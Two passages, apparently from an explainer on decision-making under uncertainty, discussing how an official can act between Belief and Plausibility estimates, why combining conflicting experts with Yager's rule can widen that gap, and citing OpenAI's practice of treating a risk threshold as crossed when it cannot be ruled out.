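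In that middle region, the official should find out what makes up the 80%. If nobody knows whether the power company's staff could restore service by hand, an exercise might settle the question for far less than $1 billion. If the missing evidence concerns models that don't exist yet, the official can choose measures that are cheap or easy to reverse, and agree in advance which test result would justify doing more. OpenAI similarly acts without conclusive evidence when it treats a threshold as crossed because it can't rule that out.

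This comparison treats Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities. Lohn warns that this interpretation isn't always valid, especially after someone has combined the judgements of conflicting experts. In the example with A and B, Yager's rule produced a gap of 0.29 between Belief and Plausibility, although both experts claimed to know everything they needed. In that case, the official would do better to spend money on finding out why they disagree than on another test.
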